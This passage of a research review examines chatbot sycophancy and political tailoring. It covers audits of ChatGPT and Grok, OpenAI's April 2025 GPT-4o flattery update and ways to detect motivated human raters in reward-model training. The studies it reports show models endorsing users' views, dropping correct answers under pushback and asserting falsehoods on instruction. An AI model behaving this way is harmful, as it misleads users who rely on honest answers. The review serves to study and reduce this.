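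The chatbots converged towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, but this did not always require endorsing a falsehood. The mainstream liberal argued that American elections are overwhelmingly secure, which is true, and the far-right character argued that people have a right to question official medical claims, which a chatbot can accept without saying anything false about vaccines. The simulated users also decided themselves when they had won the chatbot over, and they may have mistaken a polite concession for agreement.

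Follow-up questions at the end of each conversation give a better idea of whether the facts changed:

| Question | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Did many illegal immigrants vote in the 2020 presidential election? | A plain "no" in about 60–70% of replies to the far-right user, and over 85% to centrists and liberals | A plain "no" in about 65% of replies to the far-right user, and 75% to liberals |
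| What is the main cause of global warming? | Human activity, whatever the user's politics | Human activity, with slightly more mention of natural causes to conservatives |
| Do vaccines do more harm than good? | "No" in nearly every reply | "No" in over 90% of most groups of replies, and about 85–90% for the far-right user in two of the three tones |

When the chatbot didn't give conservatives a plain "no" on illegal voting, it usually acknowledged concerns or allegations before explaining that investigations had found no evidence. It mostly still stated the fact, but less firmly. ChatGPT's stated confidence that the 2020 election was secure also varied between users, even between the far-right and the mainstream conservative user. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt more to the user when a question leaves room for hedging than when a vague answer would amount to medical misinformation.

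The chatbots' recommendations changed from user to user much more than their factual claims did. Both chatbots matched news sources to the user's politics, and Grok recommended conservative authors to the far-right user over 90% of the time but to the far-left user less than 4% of the time. Someone who follows such recommendations may encounter falsehoods that the chatbot would not state.

ChatGPT also adapted its restaurant recommendations, suggesting health food and vegan places to the far-left user far more often than to anyone else. A rater defending their party has little reason to reward this. Bisbee and colleagues think the model may have learned cultural stereotypes from its training text, which could also explain some of the political tailoring.

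Their estimates are probably an upper bound, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. To look for a similar effect in real use, the researchers examined 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with older ChatGPT models. They scored the user's and ChatGPT's vocabulary from −1 for liberal to +1 for conservative, using pairs of terms such as "undocumented worker" and "illegal immigrant". When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average. ChatGPT therefore mirrored real users' political language to some extent, though repeating someone's terms concedes much less than accepting their claims.

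### Memory and long conversations

A model may respond to a user's political views even when the user doesn't mention politics in the current conversation. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT-4o a user's views on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes, either through custom instructions (a text box for information that ChatGPT should always consider) or through its memory of earlier chats. They then opened new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects.

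ChatGPT's answers reflected the politics that users' views implied, with more mentions of "economy" and "local" for users with typically Republican views and more of "democracy" and "global" for users with typically Democratic views. Both ways of storing the information had similar effects. This was a small qualitative study of emphasis and reasoning, and the researchers did not test whether ChatGPT's factual claims became less accurate.

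Researchers at Penn State and MIT had 38 people use a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, then measured how five language models responded with and without the accumulated context. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* reports that context made four of the five models more agreeable, and that a short stored profile of the user had the largest effect. Context made a model more likely to mirror the user's political views only when the model could accurately infer them.

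A model's training determines how it responds to a user's profile, so context alone cannot explain why its answers change to suit the user. Raters may have rewarded answers that fit what users revealed about themselves. But developers also deliberately train models to use personal details, and a model that adjusts its recipes for a vegetarian may adjust its account of climate policy for a conservative for the same reason. These studies show what triggers the adaptation, but they do not establish whether models learned it from raters' rewards or from developers' deliberate training.

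### Chatbots that move people away from their views

Chatbots that adapt to their users can still correct them. Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings, and ChatGPT talked some of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants out of economic misconceptions. ChatGPT was following instructions, however, so that result doesn't show whether it corrects users by default.

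Rathje and colleagues predicted that GPT-4o without special instructions would make people's attitudes more extreme in their political experiments. According to Tech Policy Press, it had no significant effect, and even a version instructed to validate the user raised extremity by only 2.68 percentage points.

In *AI Pandering*, the same model, GPT-4o, often ended up agreeing with simulated partisans. The two results are compatible because a chatbot can accept a user's framing and praise their concerns while still giving them new information. The simulated users had instructions to win the chatbot over and mostly kept their own positions, so the audit could not show how such conversations affect real people's views. How often a chatbot agrees with people is therefore a poor measure of how much it misleads them.

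### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the update that caused GPT-4o to flatter its users. In the earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

In its later account, from 2 May 2025, OpenAI said it had combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but the company suspected that their combination, including the new reward from users' clicks, had caused the flattery. Memory sometimes made the problem worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

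OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Thumbs-up clicks are one measure in such trials, so the same preference for agreeable answers could influence both training and testing. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

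The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. OpenAI said this change removed much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

This episode has the most direct link to people's ratings of all the evidence from deployed chatbots. Users were judging answers to their own messages, and OpenAI named their feedback as a likely cause. But OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model trained without that feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model's design, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI's accounts do not mention partisan falsehoods, so the episode is evidence that users' approval can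 distort a model, but not that political motives did.

### How much can be traced to raters

Testing the same model at different stages of training can narrow down the causes. Pretrained models already defer to claims in a prompt, and Yao and colleagues found that they rank the sources of those claims in the same order as the assistants later built from them. Raters cannot have taught pretrained models this behavior, because human feedback comes later in training. Models may also learn in pretraining to match their answers to a biography or party label, since pretraining teaches them to continue text consistently and text written by conservatives usually contains conservative opinions.

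The tendency to give up a correct answer when a user objects is more likely to come from later training, because Yao and colleagues found little of it in pretrained models. That explanation would also apply to the results of the "are you sure?" test and the long arguments in *SPINE*. However, Yang and colleagues found that even pretrained models abandoned their answers at high rates on mathematics and medicine questions in a test called SycEval. Some of the objections in SycEval include arguments and apparent citations. Pretrained models may have been deferring to the claims in those citations instead of giving in to the user, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem to.

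Later training also uses data other than ratings. In tests by Yang and colleagues, fine-tuning on example answers generally increased sycophancy more than any other stage, especially by making models validate users more and avoid direct advice. People may write some of those examples, so a model can learn human habits of politeness before anyone compares two answers.

One result points more towards human raters. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman selected answers with Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on AI-generated preferences. Biased feedback became less common as they chose from more answers, whereas it had become more common during the training of Claude 2, whose reward model used human judgements. They suggest that the absence of direct human bias might be the reason. But the AI that generated the preferences was prone to sycophancy, and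 the two experiments used different models and kinds of optimisation.

Developers' instructions can also lead a model to give false or slanted answers, without any influence from raters. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 more often follows system prompt instructions to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be low. Instructions and training can also reduce these problems. To make Claude more even-handed on politics, Anthropic uses its system prompt and a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers close to a written list of character traits.

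No published test of a commercial chatbot has traced a partisan falsehood to raters who wanted it to be true. Such a test would have to put the same false claims to two versions of a model that differ only in whose ratings they were trained on.

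## How to detect motivated rating

Motivated rating is easiest to detect in the ratings themselves, before training mixes its effects with other influences on the model. Ordinary preference data are rarely enough to identify it, because a rater's politics, a rater's ignorance and persuasive writing can all lead to the same choice. To tell these causes apart, a developer has to collect ratings in a way that varies each cause separately.

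### Raters from both camps judging the same pairs

The most direct test uses pairs of one true and one false answer, written to be similar in length, tone and fluency. In half of the pairs, the truth suits liberals and the falsehood suits conservatives. In the other half, the sides are reversed. Liberal and conservative raters judge every pair, so each of them meets both welcome and unwelcome truths. The developer then fits this model to their choices:

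P(A preferred to B) = σ(α × T + γ × M)

T is +1 if A is the true answer and −1 if B is. M is +1 if A suits the rater's side and B suits the other side, and −1 if the reverse holds. The weight α measures how strongly raters favour true answers, and the weight γ measures how strongly they favour answers that suit their side. If politics makes no difference, γ is zero.

The table shows what raters would choose with the weights from the earlier worked estimate, 0.24 for truth and 0.57 for congeniality:

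| | Liberals choosing the true answer | Conservatives choosing the true answer | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth suits liberals | 69% | 42% | 56% |
| The truth suits conservatives | 42% | 69% | 56% |

A developer who has not recorded the raters' politics sees only the last column. Raters who had no political bias but gave truth the same weight would also choose the true answer 56% of the time, so the developer could not tell the two pools apart.

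The test also needs raters from both political camps. If only liberals took part and they favoured left-leaning answers, the reason might be that those answers were better written. With both camps, the developer can add a third weight for an answer's slant, which applies equally to all raters. Soprano's crowd workers, for example, overrated Australian Labor statements with no sign that their own politics mattered, which is an effect of slant without congeniality.

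Party membership may be too crude a measure of a rater's side, since some conservatives support gun control. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large study of how people rate AI answers, therefore defines the two sides separately for each issue. It found that GPT's default answers had an average approval of 0.72 on the liberal side and 0.60 on the conservative side. Approval ratings alone cannot show why, because the answers may have leaned left or the facts may have been less welcome to conservatives. Having raters judge pairs of answers, one known to be true and the other known to be false, would help to separate these possibilities.

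One camp may also know more about a subject than the other. The developer can check this by estimating α separately for each camp.

### Measuring accuracy and bias separately

Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, used a similar design with single claims instead of pairs. They asked 141 Democrats and 133 Republicans to judge 80 news headlines as true or false. Half the headlines were pro-Democrat and half were pro-Republican, and half of each group were true.

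They analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell true claims from false ones from how readily they accept claims in general. It uses two formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true claims that a person accepts, and F is the share of false claims they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling true claims from false ones. A higher c means a stricter threshold for accepting claims.

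Suppose a rater gives these answers:

| Claims | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Uncongenial | 65% | 25% | 1.06 | +0.14 |

For the congenial claims, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(40%) is −0.253. Their difference, about 1.10, measures discrimination, and half their sum with the sign reversed, −0.29, is the threshold. The rater discriminates almost equally well in both rows but has a threshold 0.44 lower for congenial claims. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this difference in threshold because, with equal numbers of true and false claims, the rater is right 70% of the time in both rows, even though they accept too many congenial falsehoods and reject too many uncongenial truths.

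d′ indicates how much a reward model can learn about truth from this rater, and the gap between the thresholds indicates how much the model can learn to favour one side. Suppose, as in the worked estimate, that the rater chooses between two answers by comparing two noisy impressions. This rater would then choose a false answer over a true one about 22% of the time if both were equally congenial, 33% if only the false one were, and 14% if only the true one were.

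A rater's general strictness doesn't affect the result of these comparisons, because it applies to both answers equally. It would matter for thumbs-up clicks, where people judge one answer at a time.

This rater favors the truth in all three cases because they can tell true from false fairly well. The participants in the headline study did worse, with an average d′ of 0.52 and an average threshold gap of 0.66. The same conversion suggests that a person with those scores would choose a congenial falsehood over an uncongenial truth about 54% of the time. This is only a rough guide to how people would rate chatbot answers, since headlines give readers little evidence.

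*Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, which tested statements by politicians, also found that politics affects people's threshold for believing a statement more than their ability to tell true statements from false ones. Agreement between a statement and the participant's politics had an effect of about 0.66 on overall belief. It also slightly improved participants' ability to tell true from false, with an effect of about 0.08.

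A lower threshold for congenial claims does not prove a motive, because prior beliefs could also produce it. Hubeny and colleagues tested both explanations by checking whether the bias varied with personality. If the bias came from a wish to protect one's group, it should have been stronger in people who identified more with like-minded others or had a greater need to belong. If it came from strong prior beliefs, it should have been stronger in people who were overconfident or quick to form opinions. None of these predictions held. People with a greater need to belong were slightly less biased, though this result was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for party. A second study, on claims about COVID-19 vaccines, showed no clearer pattern.

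The scores also cannot fully separate bias from ignorance. A person who reads only partisan news may innocently pick up falsehoods that suit their side, and so accept more of them when rating, just as a motivated rater would. Similar values of d′ for the two sides' claims suggest that the rater is not much worse at judging one side's, but they don't rule this out.

### Mirrored items and payments for accuracy

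A mirrored item has two versions that differ only in which side the evidence supports. In Kahan's gun-control table, for example, swapping the column labels reverses the conclusion without changing the arithmetic. A developer could turn it into a rating task by showing raters a table from an invented study and two answers, only one of which reads the table correctly. Each rater sees one version, chosen at random.

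Suppose 75% of conservative raters answer correctly when a table of results from an invented study supports their side, and 60% do when it supports the other side. Ignorance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, because nobody could have known the results beforehand and weak arithmetic should cause the same errors in both versions of the table.

Prior belief could still explain the gap in ratings, as it explained people's misreading of the data on dry coughs. A developer could control for this by including mirrored items on subjects where raters have firm expectations but no political stake. If expectations alone produce a gap of 15 points on those items, an equal gap on gun control is weak evidence of motive.

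The developer could also ask raters what they expect before showing them the evidence, then compare liberals and conservatives with the same expectations. But as with other attempts to control for prior beliefs, party loyalty may have shaped those expectations. Raters may also take more care over an unusual table than over the ordinary answers they judge all day.

To test whether raters know which answer is true but choose their side's answer anyway, the developer offers a randomly chosen half of them a bonus for picking the true answer and estimates α and γ in each half. A smaller γ in the paid half would mean that raters can reduce their bias when they have a reason to, as in the survey experiments where payment halved the partisan gap.

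As in those surveys, a drop could also mean that paid raters think harder. They may also guess which answer the developer considers true and choose it without believing it. If the bonus raises α but leaves γ unchanged, it has probably increased effort without reducing the bias. The bias could then be sincere, or the bonus could be too small to reduce it. Sincere bias can come from prior beliefs or from motivated reasoning that the rater does not notice, and paying raters does not reveal which.

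### Inconsistent and strained raters

Developers can also check whether raters contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues examined two public datasets in which people had rated the same or very similar items more than once. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and zero to nearly the same request worded differently.

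For the second dataset, PluriHarms, the researchers calculated an inconsistency score for each rater. They divided the variation in a person's harm ratings within one theme, such as privacy, by the variation in random selections of that person's ratings. A score near 1 means that the ratings within a theme vary about as much as a random selection would.

The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts more harmful on average, which helps explain why leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. An appendix describes a simulation that compared panels of five raters drawn from everyone with panels drawn from only one half. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when all five raters came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. If the dataset had about 150 prompts, these 28 changes would account for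 the 18.6%, and removing the less consistent half would have changed the verdict on only about 11% of prompts.

These changes do not mean that the consistent raters were right. A person who gives every prompt in a theme the same score counts as highly consistent, even if some of the prompts are much more harmful than others.

A motivated rater could easily pass a consistency check. Someone who always picks their party's answer never contradicts themselves, so removing inconsistent raters would increase such people's share of the pool. In one analysis of 97 PluriHarms raters, inconsistency did not depend noticeably on politics, so there was no sign that the check would remove more raters from one political side than the other. But the sample was small, and the raters judged harm, not facts.

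Repeated items are still useful for finding raters who answer carelessly or have no real opinion, and they are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating project.

A rater's state may also bias their choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for the effects of stress, for example among workers who spend their days reading about violence and abuse. They suggest that such workers may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fraction f of the ratings comes from stressed raters, and stress raises their probability of choosing such an answer by δ, the answer's overall win rate rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a win rate of 50% becomes 53%, and the reward difference rises by about 0.12.

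The same calculation applies to political motives. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that raters who share an employer and working conditions may make similar errors. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between raters in the same group is 0.1, their ratings are only as informative as those of about 48 independent people:

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

If a developer running the test with two political camps recruits liberals through one company and conservatives through another, an effect of working conditions on the ratings could look like an effect of politics. Recruiting both camps through each company would avoid this.

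The framework makes five predictions. The most direct is that the more distressing material a rater has seen, the more they will prefer unconditional support. Testing this requires records of what each rater saw and when, which outsiders usually lack. The other four concern the trained models. For example, extra emotional support should appear mainly in answers about distress or loneliness rather than in answers to neutral questions.

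The audit looks for this pattern using 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety questions. It collects at least five answers to each prompt from every model and measures features such as how soon the answer validates the user's feelings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet reported results. Their planned pilot compares three training stages of Tülu 3 and is meant to test the measurements, not whether stressed raters caused the behaviour. GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the newly generated preference pairs for that model, which further complicates the comparison.

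The framework's general warning about evaluating reward models also applies to motivated rating. Developers often evaluate a reward model by how well it predicts ratings held back from training. If the same biased raters produced those ratings, a reward model that has learned their bias will score well.

### Testing a reward model without rater data

Outsiders rarely know anything about the raters, but they can test a public reward model. For example, they can change the user's stated identity in the prompt, keep the answers the same and compare the rewards. This comparison requires care because the Bradley–Terry formula compares only answers to the same prompt, so rewards for different prompts have no common scale.

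The solution is to compare the difference between two answers. Suppose a user says that climate change is a hoax, and a reward model gives these scores:

| User's stated identity | Endorsing answer | Correcting answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2.1 | 1.9 | +0.2 |
| Liberal | 1.4 | 1.8 | −0.4 |

Changing the identity from liberal to conservative shifts the difference between the two answers' scores by 0.6 in favour of the falsehood. The score of the answer endorsing the falsehood rises by 0.7, but the other answer's score also rises by 0.1, and that shared increase would not affect training.

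In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to race and gender. They used a public Skywork reward model to score answers to pairs of prompts that differed only in the person's race or gender. The answers in each pair were identical except for words such as "he" and "she". On average, rewards were about 0.24 higher when the prompt described a white person instead of a black person, or a man instead of a woman.

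This constant advantage does not affect a training method that compares answers only within the same prompt. But Demir and colleagues also found that answers earned a bonus of about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender when scored under the version of the prompt they were written for. That bonus does affect training, because it rewards a model for tailoring its answers to the person's identity. A political version of the test would look for the same kind of bonus, using only factual claims whose truth does not depend on who is asking.

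Other versions of the identity swap are harder to interpret. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) adds phrases such as "I am a woman" to the start of the answers, which isolates the effect of the words but does not resemble normal use. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, varied users' psychological profiles and found that reward models differed in which users they scored highest. The same vulnerable user received the highest scores from one model and the lowest from another. Some of this variation may reflect arbitrary differences in scale between prompts.

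A prompt with no stated identity may not be a neutral baseline, because the chatbots that Törnberg and Schimmel tested tended to assume that an unidentified user wanted Democratic answers. If reward models do something similar, comparing the anonymous prompt with a liberal one would understate how much identity matters. Comparing the liberal and conservative prompts directly is safer.

A second method compares false beliefs from opposite sides. One prompt might call climate change a hoax, and another might say that nuclear power kills more people per unit of electricity than coal, a falsehood likely to appeal to some environmentalists. For each prompt, the tester calculates the mean reward gap, which is positive when endorsing answers score higher:

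| Falsehood that suits the right | Falsehood that suits the left | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Positive gap | Positive gap | Agreeing with the user on both sides |
| Positive gap | Negative gap | The right's falsehood but not the left's |
| Negative gap | Positive gap | The left's falsehood but not the right's |
| Negative gap | Negative gap | Correcting both |

Shapira and colleagues point out that the first pattern can occur even when the preference data cover both sides of an issue. A test of general political lean could miss it. A real test would need many falsehoods on each side, matched for difficulty, because with only one from each side, the facts about one may be better known than the facts about the other.

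The reward model may also simply get the fact wrong. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) handles a similar problem in chatbots by analysing only questions that the model answers correctly when the user expresses no opinion. A tester could likewise keep only claims for which the reward model scores the true answer higher when the question is neutral. If it then scores the false answer higher when the user believes the claim, ignorance is a less likely explanation.

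This filter works only for the reward model's knowledge, not the raters', so it cannot distinguish motivated ratings from ignorant or polite ones. The network may also have linked certain opinions with certain identities before it was trained on any ratings.

Yang and colleagues looked for training data that might teach a model to be sycophantic. They compared a model's internal activity on 450 sycophantic answers and their non-sycophantic counterparts, and found a pattern that they could strengthen or weaken to change the model's behaviour. They then measured how strongly each training dataset produced that pattern. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets contained example answers for fine-tuning, not preference comparisons. A high score suggests, but does not prove, that a dataset contributes to sycophancy. It also cannot distinguish politeness from motivated reasoning,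 because a polite example answer may produce the same pattern as one written to defend the writer's party.

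## Choosing the raters and setting the rating task

A developer who suspects motivated rating can change who rates the answers, what raters read before rating and what question they are asked. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from studies of people judging news articles or scientific claims. It shows how much the judgements improve, but not how much more truthful a chatbot trained on them would be.

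### Balancing the political camps

The simplest remedy for a politically lopsided pool of raters is to recruit equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. If the two groups err in opposite directions, their errors partly cancel when the developer averages the ratings.

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested this on 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles.

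The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. A politically balanced crowd of eight people who also saw the publisher's name did about as well, with a correlation of 0.58 between its average rating and the fact-checkers' average. A crowd of 22 reached 0.66. A crowd that didn't see the publisher's name needed 12 people to come close to the fact-checkers' agreement with one another.

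Resnick and colleagues, who later used the same articles, point out that this comparison favours the crowd. It sets the crowd against the average of three fact-checkers, but each fact-checker only against another individual. An average contains less random error, so it is easier to predict. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with the other three as well as they agree with one another, the fourth's correlation with their average would be

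0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.72

By that standard, the crowd of 22 does somewhat worse than one fact-checker. Resnick and colleagues reach the same conclusion from data in the original study's appendix, where about 50 lay raters did slightly worse than one fact-checker. That is still a good result, given that each rating took 36 seconds and a crowd of ten cost about 90 cents per article.

Balancing crowds politically did not reduce accuracy much either. Crowds of Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than crowds of Republicans did, but not significantly more than balanced crowds did.

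Resnick and colleagues offer a simple model that shows what balance can and cannot do:

judgement = truth + group offset + rater noise

The group offset is the amount by which a camp's average misses the truth, whether through bias or lack of knowledge. Adding raters reduces the noise but not the offset. Suppose an article deserves a 6 on a seven-point scale of how misleading it is. If liberals give it 7 on average and conservatives give it 5, a balanced pool averages 6. If both camps believe the article's false claim and give it 3, the pool averages 3, and a thousand more raters would only make that average more stable.

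Opposing biases also have to be the same size to cancel. If liberals rate an article 2 points too high and conservatives rate it half a point too low, the average rating from a balanced pool is still 0.75 points too high. Ditto and colleagues found that the two camps' biases can differ greatly on a single issue, so equal numbers will not cancel them on every question. Allen and colleagues note that the United States is a convenient case because its two camps are about equally large. Where one group greatly outnumbers another, a representative crowd could rate the majority's falsehoods about the minority as true.

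Even a well-balanced pool of raters can choose only among the answers it sees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that when a model wrote four answers to an everyday prompt in the usual way, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no answer expressing traditional values, or none stressing economic and physical security. Asking one model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. That experiment concerned values, whereas for a factual prompt the developer would need to make sure at least one answer in each set is true.

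### Looking for evidence before rating

Raters who go by their first impression may favour the answer that fits what they already believe. Resnick and colleagues tested whether looking at outside evidence helps by randomly assigning crowd workers to one of three tasks. Some read an article and rated how misleading it was. Others first had to search for evidence about it and submit the best link they found. A third group reviewed links from those searches, including the ones most popular with liberals, moderates and conservatives. For each of 368 articles, 18 raters from each of these political groups did each task.

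To compare the crowds with experts, the researchers measured how well a panel's average rating predicted the rating of a journalist outside the panel. One journalist predicted another's ratings with a correlation of 0.65. They then worked out how many lay raters it took to do equally well:

| | No research | Own search | Links from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' ratings, all articles | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
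| The same, political articles from Facebook | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Lay raters equal to one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Lay raters equal to two journalists | More than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Lay raters equal to three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |

Doing their own searches and reviewing the same links both reduced disagreement between the camps, especially on political articles. People who did their own searches disagreed more with one another than people who reviewed the same links, but large groups of them predicted the journalists' judgments better. Resnick and colleagues suggest that people who read the same links make the same mistakes, which averaging cannot remove.

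Asking raters to research articles need not make ratings more expensive. Workers earned 50 cents per article without research and a dollar with it, but by the figures in the table, about half as many workers are needed to match one journalist when they do research, so the match costs about $4 either way.

Research made the most difference for conservatives. Without it, even 18 conservative raters together could not match one journalist, but between five and six could after doing their own searches. Liberals needed three or four raters without research and about two with it. Searching may have corrected a conservative bias, or the journalists may have shared some of the liberals' slant and searching may have led conservatives to sources with the same slant. Resnick and colleagues say they cannot use their data to separate ideological bias from differences in expertise, or to show which camp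 was closer to the truth.

The search task also had more complicated instructions, and more people dropped out or failed the qualifying quiz, so the remaining workers may have been unusually careful. The articles were weeks or months old, which gave fact-checkers time to publish corrections that the workers could find. On a second collection of articles, taken from popular mainstream and low-quality news sites, doing research hardly changed how much liberals and conservatives agreed.

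In a rating project, the rater in the climate example would have to find a source on global warming before choosing between the two answers. A committed rater could still search for a page that calls global warming a hoax. Participants in this experiment could have done the same, but the camps still moved closer together.

### Separating the author from the rater

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward sycophancy more when they rate answers to their own prompts. If they are right, a developer can easily remedy this by sending each prompt to raters who did not write it and, if the developer records raters' politics, including people from both sides. It can also ignore users' clicks when a question depends on a disputed fact.

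The role raters are told to take may also matter. The hh-rlhf workers were told to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. This could bring back part of the problem, because a stranger who imagines being the user may reward what the user wants to hear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that such differences in role help explain why their three datasets reward agreement to such different degrees, but they did not vary the role while keeping the prompts and answers the same.

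Excluding users as raters loses information that only they have. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and outside judges can miss such failures. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) compared an automated evaluation of Carebot, a chatbot for young caregivers, with the opinions of caregivers who discussed their own concerns with it. Carebot scored higher than the alternative in the automated evaluation, but the caregivers rated it no higher overall and more often found its replies too practical. The choice of automated judge may explain part of the gap, since the same model had written Carebot's training examples.

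Human experts have similar trouble. In *Substance over Style* (2025), three experts read 155 conversations between people and coaching chatbots and answered the same 19 questions as the users. Agreement was highest on fairly objective questions about goal setting and much lower on questions about the users' personal impressions.

These results suggest asking different raters different questions about the same answer. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, a stranger can judge whether the answer is accurate, because the facts do not depend on who is asking. The parent can better judge whether the answer dealt with the worry behind the question.

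### Asking about accuracy and paying for it

Most preference data record a single overall choice, which mixes accuracy with tone, clarity and usefulness. A rater who accepts that an answer corrected them, but who enjoyed an answer that endorsed their view more, can't report both judgments. Asking separately which answer is more accurate and which they prefer would let them do so.

In the earlier example, a correction persuades 34 of 100 raters who share a false belief, but seven of those 34 still vote for the answer that endorses it. Honest replies to a separate question about accuracy would recover those seven votes. The endorsing answer's advantage in reward would drop from about 0.99 to 0.66, but it would still get the higher reward because most of the raters believe the falsehood. Separate questions therefore help when raters know better but do little about sincere error.

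Resnick and colleagues similarly used separate questions to ask workers how misleading an article was and how harmful it would be if people were misinformed about the topic. They worried that some workers would otherwise give a low score to a false article about something trivial. They did not test how much the extra question helped.

Testers can overlook sycophancy if nobody asks them to look for it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI told its testers to focus on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy.

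The criteria in the instructions can also change the trained model, at least when an AI applies them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote two sets of grading instructions for each of 20 values, such as empathy and courtesy. One set told an AI judge to reward the value, and the other told it to prioritize an opposing aim, usually accuracy or frank criticism. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on the judge's scores. After 1,000 training steps, the models rewarded for these values agreed with users inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the models trained with the opposing instructions. The researchers picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Among randomly chosen values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. Human raters may also follow such instructions less closely than an AI judge.

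Paying for accuracy gives raters a reason to choose the true answer even when they dislike it. The developer includes some pairs for which it knows the true answer, without telling raters which pairs these are, and pays a bonus for each correct choice. Suppose the bonus is a dollar and a rater thinks their side's answer has a 40% chance of being true. Choosing it earns 40 cents on average and choosing the other earns 60, so siding with their group costs the rater 20 cents. But if their side's answer is false and a rater is 90% sure it is true, that rater expects to earn 80 cents more by choosing it. The bonus then gives them no reason to change their answer, though it may prompt them to check it.

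Small payments for accuracy halved partisan gaps in surveys of factual beliefs, but no published experiment seems to have tested such payments on people who compare chatbot answers. Even if payments worked there, they would not prevent every error. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators for accuracy, and the evaluators still approved many persuasive false answers.

A developer who pays bonuses also has to decide which answers earn them. Allen and colleagues paid a flat fee because they wanted a crowd that nobody could accuse of liberal bias, and rewarding agreement with fact-checkers would have exposed the crowd to the complaints people make about fact-checkers. A developer could avoid those complaints by paying raters for agreeing with one another, but then a rater who knows that a popular belief is false would lose the bonus by saying so. Bonuses are easiest to defend on questions with an undisputed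 answer, such as an official unemployment figure, and they may do little to change how raters judge other questions.

### Trained and expert raters

Experts make fewer random errors than lay raters. In the study by Resnick and colleagues, two journalists' ratings correlated at 0.65, compared with 0.47 for two lay raters who had done their own searches. It is less clear that expertise reduces partisan bias.

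The fact-checkers whom Allen and colleagues hired agreed less on political articles (average correlation 0.56) than on other articles (0.69), so expertise evidently did not settle political questions as well as others. This does not prove bias, since political claims may be vaguer or harder to check, and discussions with the fact-checkers about an initial batch of articles showed that they had reasons for disagreeing and had not been careless. The journalists in Resnick's study agreed more with liberal raters than with conservative ones, which could be because the journalists and liberals shared a slant or because the liberals had better judgement.

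Lay raters with more political knowledge agreed more with the fact-checkers, as did those who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking. This held for both Democrats and Republicans, so there was no sign that people mainly use knowledge to defend their side. But skill can raise accuracy on both sides of a question without narrowing the gap between them, as numeracy did in the experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues.

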